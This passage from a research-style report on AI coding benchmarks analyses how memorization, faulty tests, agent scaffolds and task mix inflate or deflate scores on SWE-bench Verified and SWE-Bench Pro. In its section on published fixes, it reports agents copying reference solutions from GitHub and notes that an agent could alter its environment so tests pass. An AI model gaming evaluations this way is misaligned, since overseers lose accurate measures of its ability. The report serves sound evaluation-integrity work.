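Here *r* is the share of tasks for which the model has a useful memory, *s₁* is its success rate on those tasks, and *s₀* is what that rate would have been without the memory. Suppose a model remembers the fixes for 18% of tasks and solves all of those. Memory adds 10.8 points to its score if it would have solved 40% of them anyway, but only 1.8 points if it would have solved 90%.

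Short fixes are probably the easiest to remember, but they also tend to be the easiest to work out, which limits how much memory can raise a score. Memory helps most when the tests require something that the description leaves out, as in the `edit_only` task, because *s₀* is then close to zero. OpenAI found many such faulty tests in a separate review and reports evidence that exposed models are more likely to pass them, but it gives no figure. The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of Verified, so this kind of memory added at most about 6 points to its score. The true figure may well be lower, since a model can sometimes guess a parameter's name from the conventions of the surrounding code.

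An example from outside coding shows how little exposure can matter. In the system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model made available only to selected partners in 2026, Anthropic examined several benchmarks for contamination, including CharXiv Reasoning, which asks questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic found most of that benchmark's question-and-answer pairs in its training data. It then altered 100 questions so that the correct answers changed, while trying to keep the difficulty the same. Mythos Preview and the two competing models Anthropic tested all scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals.

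A similar experiment on coding tasks has to change what the model might remember without changing the task, which is difficult in a codebase of several hundred thousand lines.

### Disguising a repository

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* introduces SchrodingerRepo, a system that changes each repository's appearance at four levels without changing its behaviour.

1. A language model rewords the issue. A second model compares the two versions and restores any requirement that the first one lost.

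2. The system renames the project's files, modules, functions and classes. It splits each name into words and replaces each word with a plausible alternative, which it then uses everywhere. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`, and every other name containing "Query" would then contain "Ledger". Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same.

3. The system changes the order of functions and classes within a file, while keeping any order that the program depends on.

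4. A coding agent rewrites the code around the bug in a different style, without fixing the bug.

At the second level, a translator between the agent and the repository replaces the names in everything the agent reads and converts them back in every command the agent issues, so the stored files don't change. The third and fourth levels alter the code itself, so the researchers ran the benchmark's tests on each new version. They kept a version only if the pass-to-pass tests still passed and the fail-to-pass tests still failed, which indicates that the bug was still there and nothing else had broken. People also checked 100 random tasks at each level. After the agent finished, the system translated its change back into the original names and graded it with the usual tests.

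All agents ran in mini-swe-agent with a limit of 250 actions. The researchers made three versions of each task at each level and averaged the results. The table shows resolve rates on Verified for each level alone and for all four together.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Code reordered | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
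| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's score fell the most, by 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage in the recall experiment. If the disguise had made no difference on the other 200, its score on the whole benchmark would have fallen by 8.6 points, within the range of the other three models, which lost 11.2, 8.4 and 6.0 points.

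Changing the names caused most of the drop in scores. On its own it lowered each model's score by between 6.0 and 7.4 points, and for DeepSeek-v4-Flash the other three levels together added nothing to the drop. Rewording the issue made almost no difference. The levels are not quite comparable, though, because the renaming covered the whole repository, while the reordering and rewriting covered only the files or passages that the gold patch touches. Rewriting all of Django might have lowered the scores further.

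The agents also took more actions and read more tokens when the code was disguised. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 19.8 actions per task, up from 11.3, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash averaged 99.8, up from 46.2. Both models read about three and a half times as many tokens. More than 80% of the extra actions were moving around the repository, searching it, reading files and running small experiments. The rest were editing and testing.

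In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in Django. Django generates a display method for certain fields, and the bug made it overwrite a method of the same name that the programmer had written. In the original repository, the agent searched for the method's usual name, immediately found the two relevant files and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, it had to list directories, read tests and build a small reproduction of the bug, which took 217 actions in total. It submitted the same patch both times, so familiarity with the code reduced the work but didn't raise the score.

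A run that takes 217 actions is close to the limit of 250, and other runs may have hit it. Some of the lost points could therefore come from tasks that the agents would have solved with a higher limit. The disguise would still have caused those failures, but a company could avoid them by paying for longer runs.

### Whether the disguise makes tasks harder

The drops in score measure how much prior exposure to the code helps only if disguising a repository makes it no harder for a model that has never seen the original. The researchers checked this with 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 17.27% of the original tasks and 17.27% of the disguised versions. They conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

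This comparison suggests a way to correct the estimate:

value of exposure ≈ fall on familiar tasks − fall on unseen tasks

For GPT-5.4-mini, that gives 11.2 − 0 = 11.2 points. But the second term is very uncertain, because 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. On Verified, the model lost about a quarter of the tasks it had solved. The same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. If five tasks changed from solved to failed by luck between two runs and five changed the other way, the margin of error on the difference would be about six tasks. The check also covers only one small model, and the tasks it solved may have been the simple ones, where a disguise matters least.

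The number of actions is better evidence, because every task contributes to it, not just the 19 solved ones. GPT-5.4-mini's actions rose by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks. If strange names alone caused most of the extra searching, actions should have risen more on the new tasks too. The model took more actions on those tasks to begin with (15.8 on average, against 11.3 on Verified), as expected if it had to explore unfamiliar code anyway.

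A third experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers applied the disguise to SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about codebases, using three projects outside SWE-bench. GPT-5.4-mini's score still fell from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score barely changed, from 73.0 to 72.4, but it needed 43% more actions. Either the models knew these projects too, which is possible because all three are open source, or the new names themselves made the tasks harder.

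There is some reason to suspect that the names in code affect how well models perform. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) asked models to predict the output of short functions after changing the names in them. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters was right 63.8% of the time with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless names, and 51.8% with misleading names that suggested the wrong purpose. A smaller model, SmolLM3, showed the same pattern, with 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%.

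Fifty computer science students who had done the same exercise were less affected, scoring 40.5%, 38.7% and 38.0%. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) also found no significant link between name length and readers' accuracy, and suggests that whether names are truthful matters more than how long they are.

SchrodingerRepo's names fall somewhere between harmless and misleading. In the Django example, `storage_engine` is a fair name for the database folder it replaced, `db`. `LedgerSuite` is a worse substitute for `QuerySet`, since a ledger suggests accounting. Real company code might be unfamiliar to a model, but its programmers usually try to choose names that fit. A repository disguised with many names like `LedgerSuite` could therefore lower a model's score more than ordinary unseen code would.

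Le and colleagues tested small models on functions of a few lines, and the models had no way to look anything up. An agent that encounters `LedgerSuite` can read its definition, so the effect on an agent may be extra actions more than wrong answers.

The estimate could also be too low. A model that knows Django well may recognize its structure under other names, especially since the disguise leaves outside libraries unchanged. The drop in score doesn't include any advantage the model keeps after the disguise. The most informative check would be to disguise company code that no model has read and test several strong models on a few hundred tasks. Any drop in their scores would then be due to the disguise alone.

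### A similar fall with a different explanation

*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also altered the repositories in Verified without changing how the programs behave, and found a larger drop in scores. On average, eight models resolved 66.8% of the original tasks and 49.8% of the altered ones.

The changes were meant to make agents read more of the codebase. They routed imports through a chain of four intermediate files, so an agent could no longer see at a glance where a piece of code came from. They renamed the file that needed fixing, put near-copies of it nearby, and moved constants into separate data files. The average number of files an agent opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2.

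Li and colleagues interpret the fall as a weakness in reasoning across files, and memorization plays little part in their argument. They note that agents can usually solve Verified tasks without exploring much of the codebase. GPT-5 opened only one file in 54% of the tasks it resolved. It may have known from training which file to open, but many issues also name the faulty function or make its location obvious.

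The two studies use similar methods but interpret the results differently. The changes in *RepoMirage* add work, because even someone who had never seen Django would take longer to follow a four-step chain of imports or tell a real file from its decoys. A lower score after a behaviour-preserving change is therefore evidence of memory only if a control shows that the change doesn't lower scores on unseen code. SchrodingerRepo has such a control, though it is small.

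### Smaller estimates

Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview suggest that memorization has little effect on comparisons between models. A Claude model examined the models' patches for signs of memorization, such as distinctive comments copied from the original fix, and gave each patch a score from 0 to 1. Anthropic then removed every task that scored above a threshold for any of the models under comparison. The main threshold removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, originally 13.1 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 24.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, shrank by at most 3.5 points.

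The result concerns the lead, not the scores. If exposure had added ten points to both models' scores, removing the affected tasks would leave the lead about the same. The screen also checks for copied text, so it would not flag an agent that was already familiar with Django's code and wrote its own fix. Anthropic was also checking its own product, though it acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder tasks that Anthropic's older models failed to solve, which would count against the result.

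Anthropic made a similar statement in a footnote when it released Claude Opus 4.7, saying that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 "holds" without the flagged tasks. The blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes the footnote. The blogger objects that Anthropic still reported the full SWE-Bench Pro score of 64.3% and did not identify the flagged tasks. Without a list of those tasks, outsiders cannot calculate a score that excludes them or compare it with another company's.

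The small effect that Anthropic found is compatible with the drops under SchrodingerRepo. Anthropic measured how the gap between two models changed after removing suspicious tasks, while SchrodingerRepo measured how a single model's score changed after disguising every task. A benchmark can overstate every model's ability to work in new code and still rank the models correctly.

### Whether stronger models lose less

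Of the three models that attempted all of Verified in disguised form, DeepSeek-v4-Flash had by far the highest original score and lost the least. It lost about 8% of the tasks it had been solving, compared with 19% for GPT-5.1 and 24% for GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers attribute the difference to how thoroughly DeepSeek-v4-Flash explores a repository, even a familiar one. It takes about four times as many actions as GPT-5.4-mini, so it depends less on already knowing where to look.

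*RepoMirage* shows a similar pattern in more models. The two with the highest original scores, MiniMax-M2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each lost about 16% of the tasks they had been solving. GPT-4.1, which had the lowest score, lost 53%. A higher original score did not always go with a smaller loss, since Qwen3-Coder-Next started at 69.2%, slightly above the average, and lost 38%.

Stronger models seem to remember at least as much as weaker ones. In the exact-continuation test by Liang and colleagues, the share of tasks with a verbatim match rose from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. In the formula for points gained, a better model may remember more tasks (a higher *r*) but would also solve more of them without help (a higher *s₀*). If so, the inflation in Verified scores may have been greatest for models of moderate ability, which remembered many fixes that they could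 not have worked out on their own.

The disguise experiment included none of the strongest models now available. Claude Opus 5 solves nearly all of Verified, but we can't infer from GPT-5.4-mini's results how it would do in a disguised Django. It might find the answer by searching for longer, as DeepSeek-v4-Flash often did, and score almost as well as before.

The score drops on Verified also cannot be subtracted from the gaps between open-source and company code in SWE-Bench Pro, although the two are similar in size. OpenAI found that models recalled much less of SWE-Bench Pro, so having seen particular fixes probably adds fewer points there than on Verified. Familiarity with the projects could still add some points, and testing models on a disguised version of the 731 public tasks would help show how many.

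## Faulty tests and agent set-ups that shift scores

A model's score can change by many points with no change in its ability. Overly strict tests lower the score, weak tests raise it, and an agent can also raise it by finding the published fix online. The scaffold can raise or lower it. All of these have affected scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public set. Scale built the commercial set by the same method, so it probably contains faulty tasks too. If the two sets have different proportions of faulty tasks, that difference could account for several points of the public-private gap, or hide a real gap.

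### Tests that demand unstated details

In February 2026, OpenAI published a review of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific details of the original fix and so rejected other working solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

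The 59.4% covers only the tasks OpenAI selected, which a strong model often failed. Faulty tests can cause such failures, so the rate cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 tasks OpenAI did not select may include more with faulty tests. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%.

One of the strict tests comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, and a user filed an issue because the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the test file imports the function before running any tests. If an agent fixes the diagrams without creating a function of that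 name in the same place, Python stops with an import error and none of the tests in the file can run.

A SymPy task has the other common fault. The original pull request fixed three bugs in one function, and its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

Faults like these lower the score of a model that works only from the description, but a model that remembers the original fix can avoid this loss. GPT-5.2 did so when it recalled Django's `edit_only` parameter from the release notes. A more capable model that had never read those notes would probably have failed that task.

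OpenAI considered the 82 faulty tasks extremely hard or impossible, even for the best model or programmer. Yet Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in all of Verified when Vals AI tested it, so it passed at least 67 of the 82. Some of these tasks may be fairer than OpenAI thought, and a model can sometimes guess a function's name from the surrounding code. But memory of the original fixes could plausibly explain many of these passes, and it wouldn't help in a company's codebase. The same kind of fault can therefore lower a model's score more on company code than on public code.

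### Faults in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro when it gave up on Verified, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after the audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, running tests and reading nearby code to see whether a programmer could reasonably have inferred the missing requirements. A researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each of the 286 tasks, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1% of the public set.

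OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. The filter may also have missed many weak tests, since a wrong solution that passes attracts less attention than a failure. Among the 286 tasks, the two reviews disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

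An earlier, less formal audit found that weak tests were the most common problem. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on 100 random tasks that its author checked with help from Claude. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, the agent must let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so a solution that still requires one could pass.

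Another task has a test that is wrong. In Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the operator "is not one of" should return true for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The test requires false because the project's programmers had made a mistake that they corrected only later, so an agent that correctly follows the instructions fails.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for wrong solutions that had passed. For each passing run, an AI agent listed the task's requirements and wrote new tests for any that the solution seemed to miss. It kept a new test only if the gold patch passed it, and a second agent removed tests that asked for more than the task description did. Of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, including Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the remaining tests.

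Counting those runs as failures would cut the overall resolve rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. But the method could only lower scores, because it did not re-examine runs that the original tests had rejected. It is also strict, because it counts a solution as wrong if it breaks one requirement in an unusual case.

Datacurve, which has a coding benchmark of its own called DeepSWE, checked for both kinds of error. It drew 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations on them three times each, and had an AI judge decide whether each solution really worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. The effect on a model's score depends on how good the model is:

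score = t × (1 − f) + (1 − t) × g

Here *t* is the share of tasks that the model truly solves, *f* is the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and *g* is the share of wrong solutions that they accept. With Datacurve's rates, a model that truly solves 20% of the tasks would score 22%, and one that solves 60% would score only 49%. The two errors cancel out when a model truly solves about 26% of the tasks. Faulty tests would therefore have barely changed the best scores at launch, which were around 23%, but would lower the scores of stronger models.

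The rates cannot be the same for every model. If the tests rejected 24% of all correct work, no model could score above 76%, but OpenAI reports that models had reached 80.3%. Datacurve's sample was also small, and the company had an interest in finding fault with a rival.

TestJack and Datacurve disagree about how often weak tests pass wrong solutions. For a model that truly solves half the tasks, Datacurve's rates imply that about one pass in ten is wrong, while TestJack found one in three across its five benchmarks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, cite an automated audit in which removing faulty tasks raised average scores on Verified by 9.9%, which suggests that overly strict tests affect scores more overall. They have probably lowered strong models' scores more than weak tests have raised them, though nobody has measured both effects on a large sample.

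### Looking up the published fix

In some benchmarks, the agent's copy of a real repository has contained commits made after the task's starting point, including the fix. An agent with internet access can also visit the project's public page. Either way, it may find the answer without solving the problem, which raises its score even if the model learned nothing about the task in training.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the public set, about as much as the widest gap between public and commercial scores among the well-matched pairs.

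Dan and colleagues also describe a separate repair project in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures. Only 15 failures became passes, so chance does not explain the drop. But models differ in how often they look for the fix. With network access, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own repository in only 25 of 642 runs.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tracks how well leading models do on SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes two safeguards. CAIS hides the repository's real history while the agent works and gives it a new one with a single entry for the starting code. It also blocks GitHub's addresses. CAIS warns that a capable model might still get around these measures.

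Dan and colleagues went further by removing the fix from the stored history and cutting off all network access except the connection to the model. They also now copy the agent's changes into a clean environment and run the tests there, instead of in the environment where the agent worked, because an agent could alter that environment in ways that made the tests pass.

An agent can look up a public fix on GitHub, but not a fix from a company's private codebase, so open internet access raises only the public score. A fix left in the repository's history could raise both scores. Scale Labs does not mention either safeguard on its leaderboard page. If the 2026 public runs had open access to GitHub, some of the measured gap may come from agents looking up answers. A model that copied fixes as often as the one above could show a gap of 15 points even if it worked equally well on both kinds of code.

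### Scale's repaired version

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the original 731 public tasks and discarded 89 to produce SWE-Bench Pro V2, which has 642 tasks. They used AI agents to look for faults, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the findings of the two main audits. When the engineers changed a task description after one of those audits, another engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a fix from the new text. The change went into V2 only if that fix passed the tests.

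The table counts each task once, under its main fault.

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading software or environment causes a wrong result | 228 | 19 | Lowers it |
| Tests require something the description omits | 119 | 22 | Lowers it |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers it |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Raises it |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Raises it |
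| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

Faults that lower scores outnumber those that raise them by 403 to 56. That fits the view that strict tests did more harm than weak ones, but the count overstates the imbalance. Many of the 228 repairs in the first row changed the grading scripts, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of the project's whole collection. These changes prevent crashes and timeouts, but the old scripts may have given the right result most of the time.

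An outside check also suggests that the repairs seldom change how the tests treat the original fix, known as the gold patch. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compared 71 tasks that appear in both versions, and the gold patch got the same result under the old and new tests in 68 of them. This result is weak evidence of how the repairs affect other correct solutions, which are the ones that strict tests reject.

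One repaired task asks the agent to report an app's name, using the name of its folder if necessary. Two of Dan and colleagues' agent set-ups used the folder name and reported `Sample.app`. The test required `Sample` because the original programmer had removed the `.app` ending, a step the description didn't mention. The description now states that the ending should be removed. Dan and colleagues made more than 100 such additions. They never edited a test to match a description, and they discarded tasks whose tests were faulty.

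Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the V2 tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2%. Scores are more spread out on a subset of 51 hard tasks, ranging from 52.9% to 98.0%.

These results are good evidence that most failures by the strongest models on the original tasks were not caused by a lack of ability. Two features of V2 may raise the scores a little. Its longer descriptions deliberately give agents more help. Dan and colleagues also looked for faults by running Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task and investigating their failures, which is more likely to catch faults that affect those two models than faults that affect others. Their advantage cannot be large, since GPT-5.6 Sol finished only sixth. V2 also leaves the original fixes unchanged, so a model may still remember them.

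### How much the scaffold changes a score

Liu and colleagues collected 254 entries from SWE-bench's public leaderboards, submitted between 2023 and 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on Verified with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Among models that appeared with more than one scaffold, the median range was 15.6 points. The top 30 entries spanned only 8.8 points.

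These figures do not come from a controlled experiment. Different teams built the scaffolds at different times, and some put in much more effort than others. One company entered the same scaffold and model three times, and its result rose from 198 tasks to 314, presumably because it improved the scaffold between entries.

The best scaffold also depends on the model. Liu and colleagues found that one scaffold beat another with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o, a swing of 15.1 points. Evaluators therefore cannot correct a leaderboard by adjusting scores by a fixed amount for each scaffold.

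CAIS made a more controlled comparison on SWE-Bench Pro's original public set. It ran OpenAI models in both Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the agent only a command line, and OpenAI's own Codex.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Difference (points) | Score reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 | 52.4% |

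CAIS reports an even larger difference, 25 points, for the older GPT-5. The strongest model in the comparison gained least from Codex, so scaffolds may matter less as models improve. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy for open-weight models on V2. A company's own scaffold does not always give the best result. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic reported.

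Changing the scaffold can reverse the order of two models on the same tasks. GPT-5.4 is 7.2 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on Scale's public leaderboard but 6.2 points behind it in CAIS's runs with Terminus-2. This 13.4-point swing is larger than the 10.9-point swing between the two models from Scale's public set to its commercial set. CAIS also blocked access to GitHub and may have used different time limits, so the scaffold is not the only possible cause. Even so, it would be unwise to conclude from Scale's results that Opus 4.6 is especially good at company code.

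Scale's four best-matched pairs appear to use the same scaffold for the public and private sets, so the gap in scores is probably not due to a difference in scaffolds. That scaffold may still work better on public code, which only runs with several scaffolds on both sets could show.

### What unequal faults could do to the gap

Scale's human checks for both sets missed the faults that OpenAI and Dan and colleagues later found in the public tasks, and there is no reason to think the checks worked much better on company code.

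However, the share of faulty tasks may differ between the two sets. Early-stage startups may write fewer tests than established open-source projects, which would make weak tests more common and raise the commercial score. But annotators may also have found it harder to describe a task fully in a codebase with little documentation, and missing details would lower the score.

Suppose a model truly solves 60% of the tasks in the public set, where the tests reject 20% of correct solutions and accept 5% of wrong ones. The formula above gives a score of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 50%. The table compares this with two imaginary commercial sets.

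| Set | Tasks truly solved | Correct work rejected | Wrong work accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 60% | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Commercial, with stricter tests | 60% | 30% | 5% | 44% |
| Commercial, harder but with looser tests | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

In the first commercial set, the model is as good at company code as at public code, but stricter tests create a six-point gap in scores. In the second, the model is ten points worse at company code, but looser tests raise its score enough that no gap appears.

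The public and commercial scores can differ even if the tests are equally faulty in both sets. If the model has memorized enough of the public projects to pass half of the tests that would otherwise reject its correct work, its public score rises from 50% to 56%. Its commercial score stays at 50% because it has not memorized the company code.

The same formula shows how much the two sets' tests would have to differ to explain the real gaps. At a true success rate of 60%, each extra percentage point of correct work that the tests reject lowers the score by 0.6 points. To produce Opus 4.6's gap of 4.8 points, the commercial tests would have to reject 8 percentage points more of the correct work than the public tests do, which is quite possible. To produce GPT-5.4's gap of 15.7 points, they would have to reject 26 percentage points more, which seems unlikely. Faulty tests could therefore fully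 explain the smaller gaps, but probably not the largest.

V2 does not settle the question, because it covers only the public set. Comparing new V2 scores with existing commercial scores would be even less reliable, because the V2 tasks have been repaired and are run with strict limits on network access, while the commercial tasks have not been repaired and may not have been run with the same limits.

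In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every published score should come with an audit trail covering the faults found, the tasks removed and the steps taken against leaks, and that the same should apply to companies' internal benchmarks. Ganhotra also criticizes OpenAI for publishing audit results without saying which tasks were faulty. Outsiders have neither the tasks in the commercial set nor an audit of them. Scale could check these 276 tasks as it checked the public ones and publish only the number of faults of each kind, without revealing any of the companies' code. At the pace of the V2 review, that would take engineers about 150 hours.

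## How company code and company tasks differ

Company tasks often have vaguer descriptions, need larger changes and depend on internal libraries and tools, so models may score lower on them simply because the work is harder. In studies at Google, Meta and Alibaba, scores within one company's code varied by 18 to 47 points depending on the task. By comparison, the widest gap between public and commercial scores among SWE-Bench Pro's well-matched pairs is about 16 points.

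### Google's bugs and SWE-bench's

*Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent called Passerine on 178 bugs from Google's internal issue tracker. People reported 78 of them, and automated checkers filed the other 100. Half of those 100 were errors such as invalid memory access, which tools called sanitizers detect, and half were tests whose result depended on the order they ran in. Passerine used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and had 20 attempts at each bug.

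| Reported by | Bugs | At least one attempt passed the tests | At least one attempt was correct on manual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Test-order checker | 50 | 68% | 24% |

The scores are out of date, and they are higher than a resolve rate would be because each bug got 20 attempts. The difference between the rows is still informative because the model, agent and company were the same throughout. Overall, Passerine passed the tests for 73% of the machine-filed bugs, 47 points more than for the human-filed ones.

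Machine-filed reports usually name the failing test and give the commands that reproduce the failure. When Passerine failed to fix these bugs, it had still edited the right file in 53.8% of attempts, compared with 3.5% for human-filed bugs. The human-filed bugs also needed more complex fixes, so report quality explains only part of the difference.

Rondon and colleagues did not report results for Passerine on SWE-bench, so they did not measure a gap between its public and private performance. They compared SWE-bench with a random sample of 2,000 bug fixes from inside Google. Only 18% of Google's bug descriptions contained two or more terms that looked like names from the code, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench. An agent can search for such names, so a bug is harder to locate without them.

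Google's fixes also touched up to twice as many files as SWE-bench's. Only about 40% of them changed fewer than 100 lines, while nearly all of SWE-bench's did. The paper also puts the 90th percentile for internal bug fixes at 150 lines, but that figure probably describes a different set of fixes, because otherwise about half of all fixes would be between 100 and 150 lines long. The 178 test bugs were easier than this sample because the researchers had excluded fixes of 150 lines or more, reports with screenshots, and tests that required names no programmer could infer.

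A second Google study, *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (2025), comes closer to a direct comparison. It used an adapted version of LIBRO, a method in which a language model writes a test that reproduces a reported bug. The original LIBRO had produced a plausible test for 33% of the bugs in Defects4J, a public collection of Java bugs. The adapted version did so for only 10% of Google's bugs, possibly because they were more complex. The model's prior exposure to Defects4J, which had been public for years, could also have contributed to the gap.

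### The mix of tasks

Scores vary widely even within SWE-Bench Pro's public set, which contains no company code. Deng and colleagues found that most models did better in Go and Python, where some resolved over 30% of tasks, than in JavaScript and TypeScript, where results ranged from almost nothing to over 30%. Scores also fell sharply as fixes involved more files. On fixes involving ten or more files, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 stayed above 10%, while open-weight models fell close to zero. That category has only 20 to 30 tasks, so its exact figures are unreliable.

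Suppose a model resolves 30% of tasks in one language and 10% in another. It will score 22% on a set with 60% of its tasks in the easier language, and 14% on a set with 20%. That eight-point difference is about the size of GPT-5's gap between the public and commercial sets at launch. Reweighting the commercial score to match the public language mix would remove this effect, but Deng and colleagues published the breakdown by language only for the public set.

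Models can also score well on private code if the tasks are easy enough. In *Benchmark Factory*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) built several benchmarks from merged changes in Meta's private repositories. To check their method, they made one set of 57 tasks deliberately trivial, each a change of one to five lines in a single file. Four Claude models passed between 91% and 95% of these tasks. A similar group of models passed between 64% and 73% of 52 tasks from a harder set, where each change covered at least 50 lines in three to six files.

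GPT-5.5 graded each change by comparing it with the original instead of running tests, so these scores are not resolve rates. Their overall level also depends partly on the benchmark design, because Shahidi and colleagues had an AI agent revise each benchmark until every model scored between 10% and 85%, for example by selecting larger changes or raising the pass mark. Even so, results on the trivial set suggest that unfamiliar code alone is not much of an obstacle when the change is small.

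### Vague tickets

An issue on a public project often comes from a stranger, who has to explain the problem from the beginning, while an employee can assume that colleagues know the product and its history. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in Harvest, a benchmark of 132 requests that Meta's developers had typed into a coding assistant. The developers used internal names without explaining them, referred to earlier changes by number, and told the agent to copy an example from elsewhere in the code. One reported a broken search filter and asked the agent to make it work the same way as another file.

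Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.2% of the tasks, the most of the five models tested. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about a point behind, and the lowest score was 42.9%. Opus 4.6 scored higher on Meta's private code than on Scale's public set, where it scored 51.9%. Harvest's changes are smaller, with a median of 39 lines in two files. Its tasks come only from sessions in which a developer accepted the assistant's code and merged it, so they exclude requests that the assistant could not handle. A company benchmark can therefore produce a higher score than a public one when its tasks are selected differently.

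The tasks at Alibaba were far larger. In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 43 product requirement documents, which describe what a new feature must do, along with the codebase the feature had to fit into. The median reference change was 1,465 lines in 15 files, about 100 times as many lines as a typical SWE-bench fix. A language model judged how far each agent's code met 750 acceptance criteria that experts had checked. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 78.1 out of 100, but fully delivered only 6 of the 43 features (14.0%). It scored 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The difference in the amount of work required could explain almost all of that gap, without any effect from exposure.

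Some criteria followed directly from the wording of the document, but others were implicit, and agents had to infer them from its purpose. Eight models averaged 75.0 on tasks where fewer than a quarter of the criteria were implicit and 56.8 on tasks where more than half were. The number of lines or files changed had almost no correlation with the score. Scale's results did show a correlation with size, and the difference may be because nearly all of Alibaba's tasks were large and agents received partial credit. With only 43 tasks, neither pattern is certain.

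An agent can sometimes recover missing details by reading nearby code, but the code doesn't contain some of them. Engineers at Meta reviewed 58 verdicts in *Benchmark Factory* and judged five to be wrong. In all five, the grader had failed an agent for omitting something the description never mentioned, such as the permitted values of a setting. A programmer would ask a colleague. Like many failures on SWE-Bench Pro's overly strict tests, these five failures came from missing information rather than a lack of ability.

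### Internal libraries

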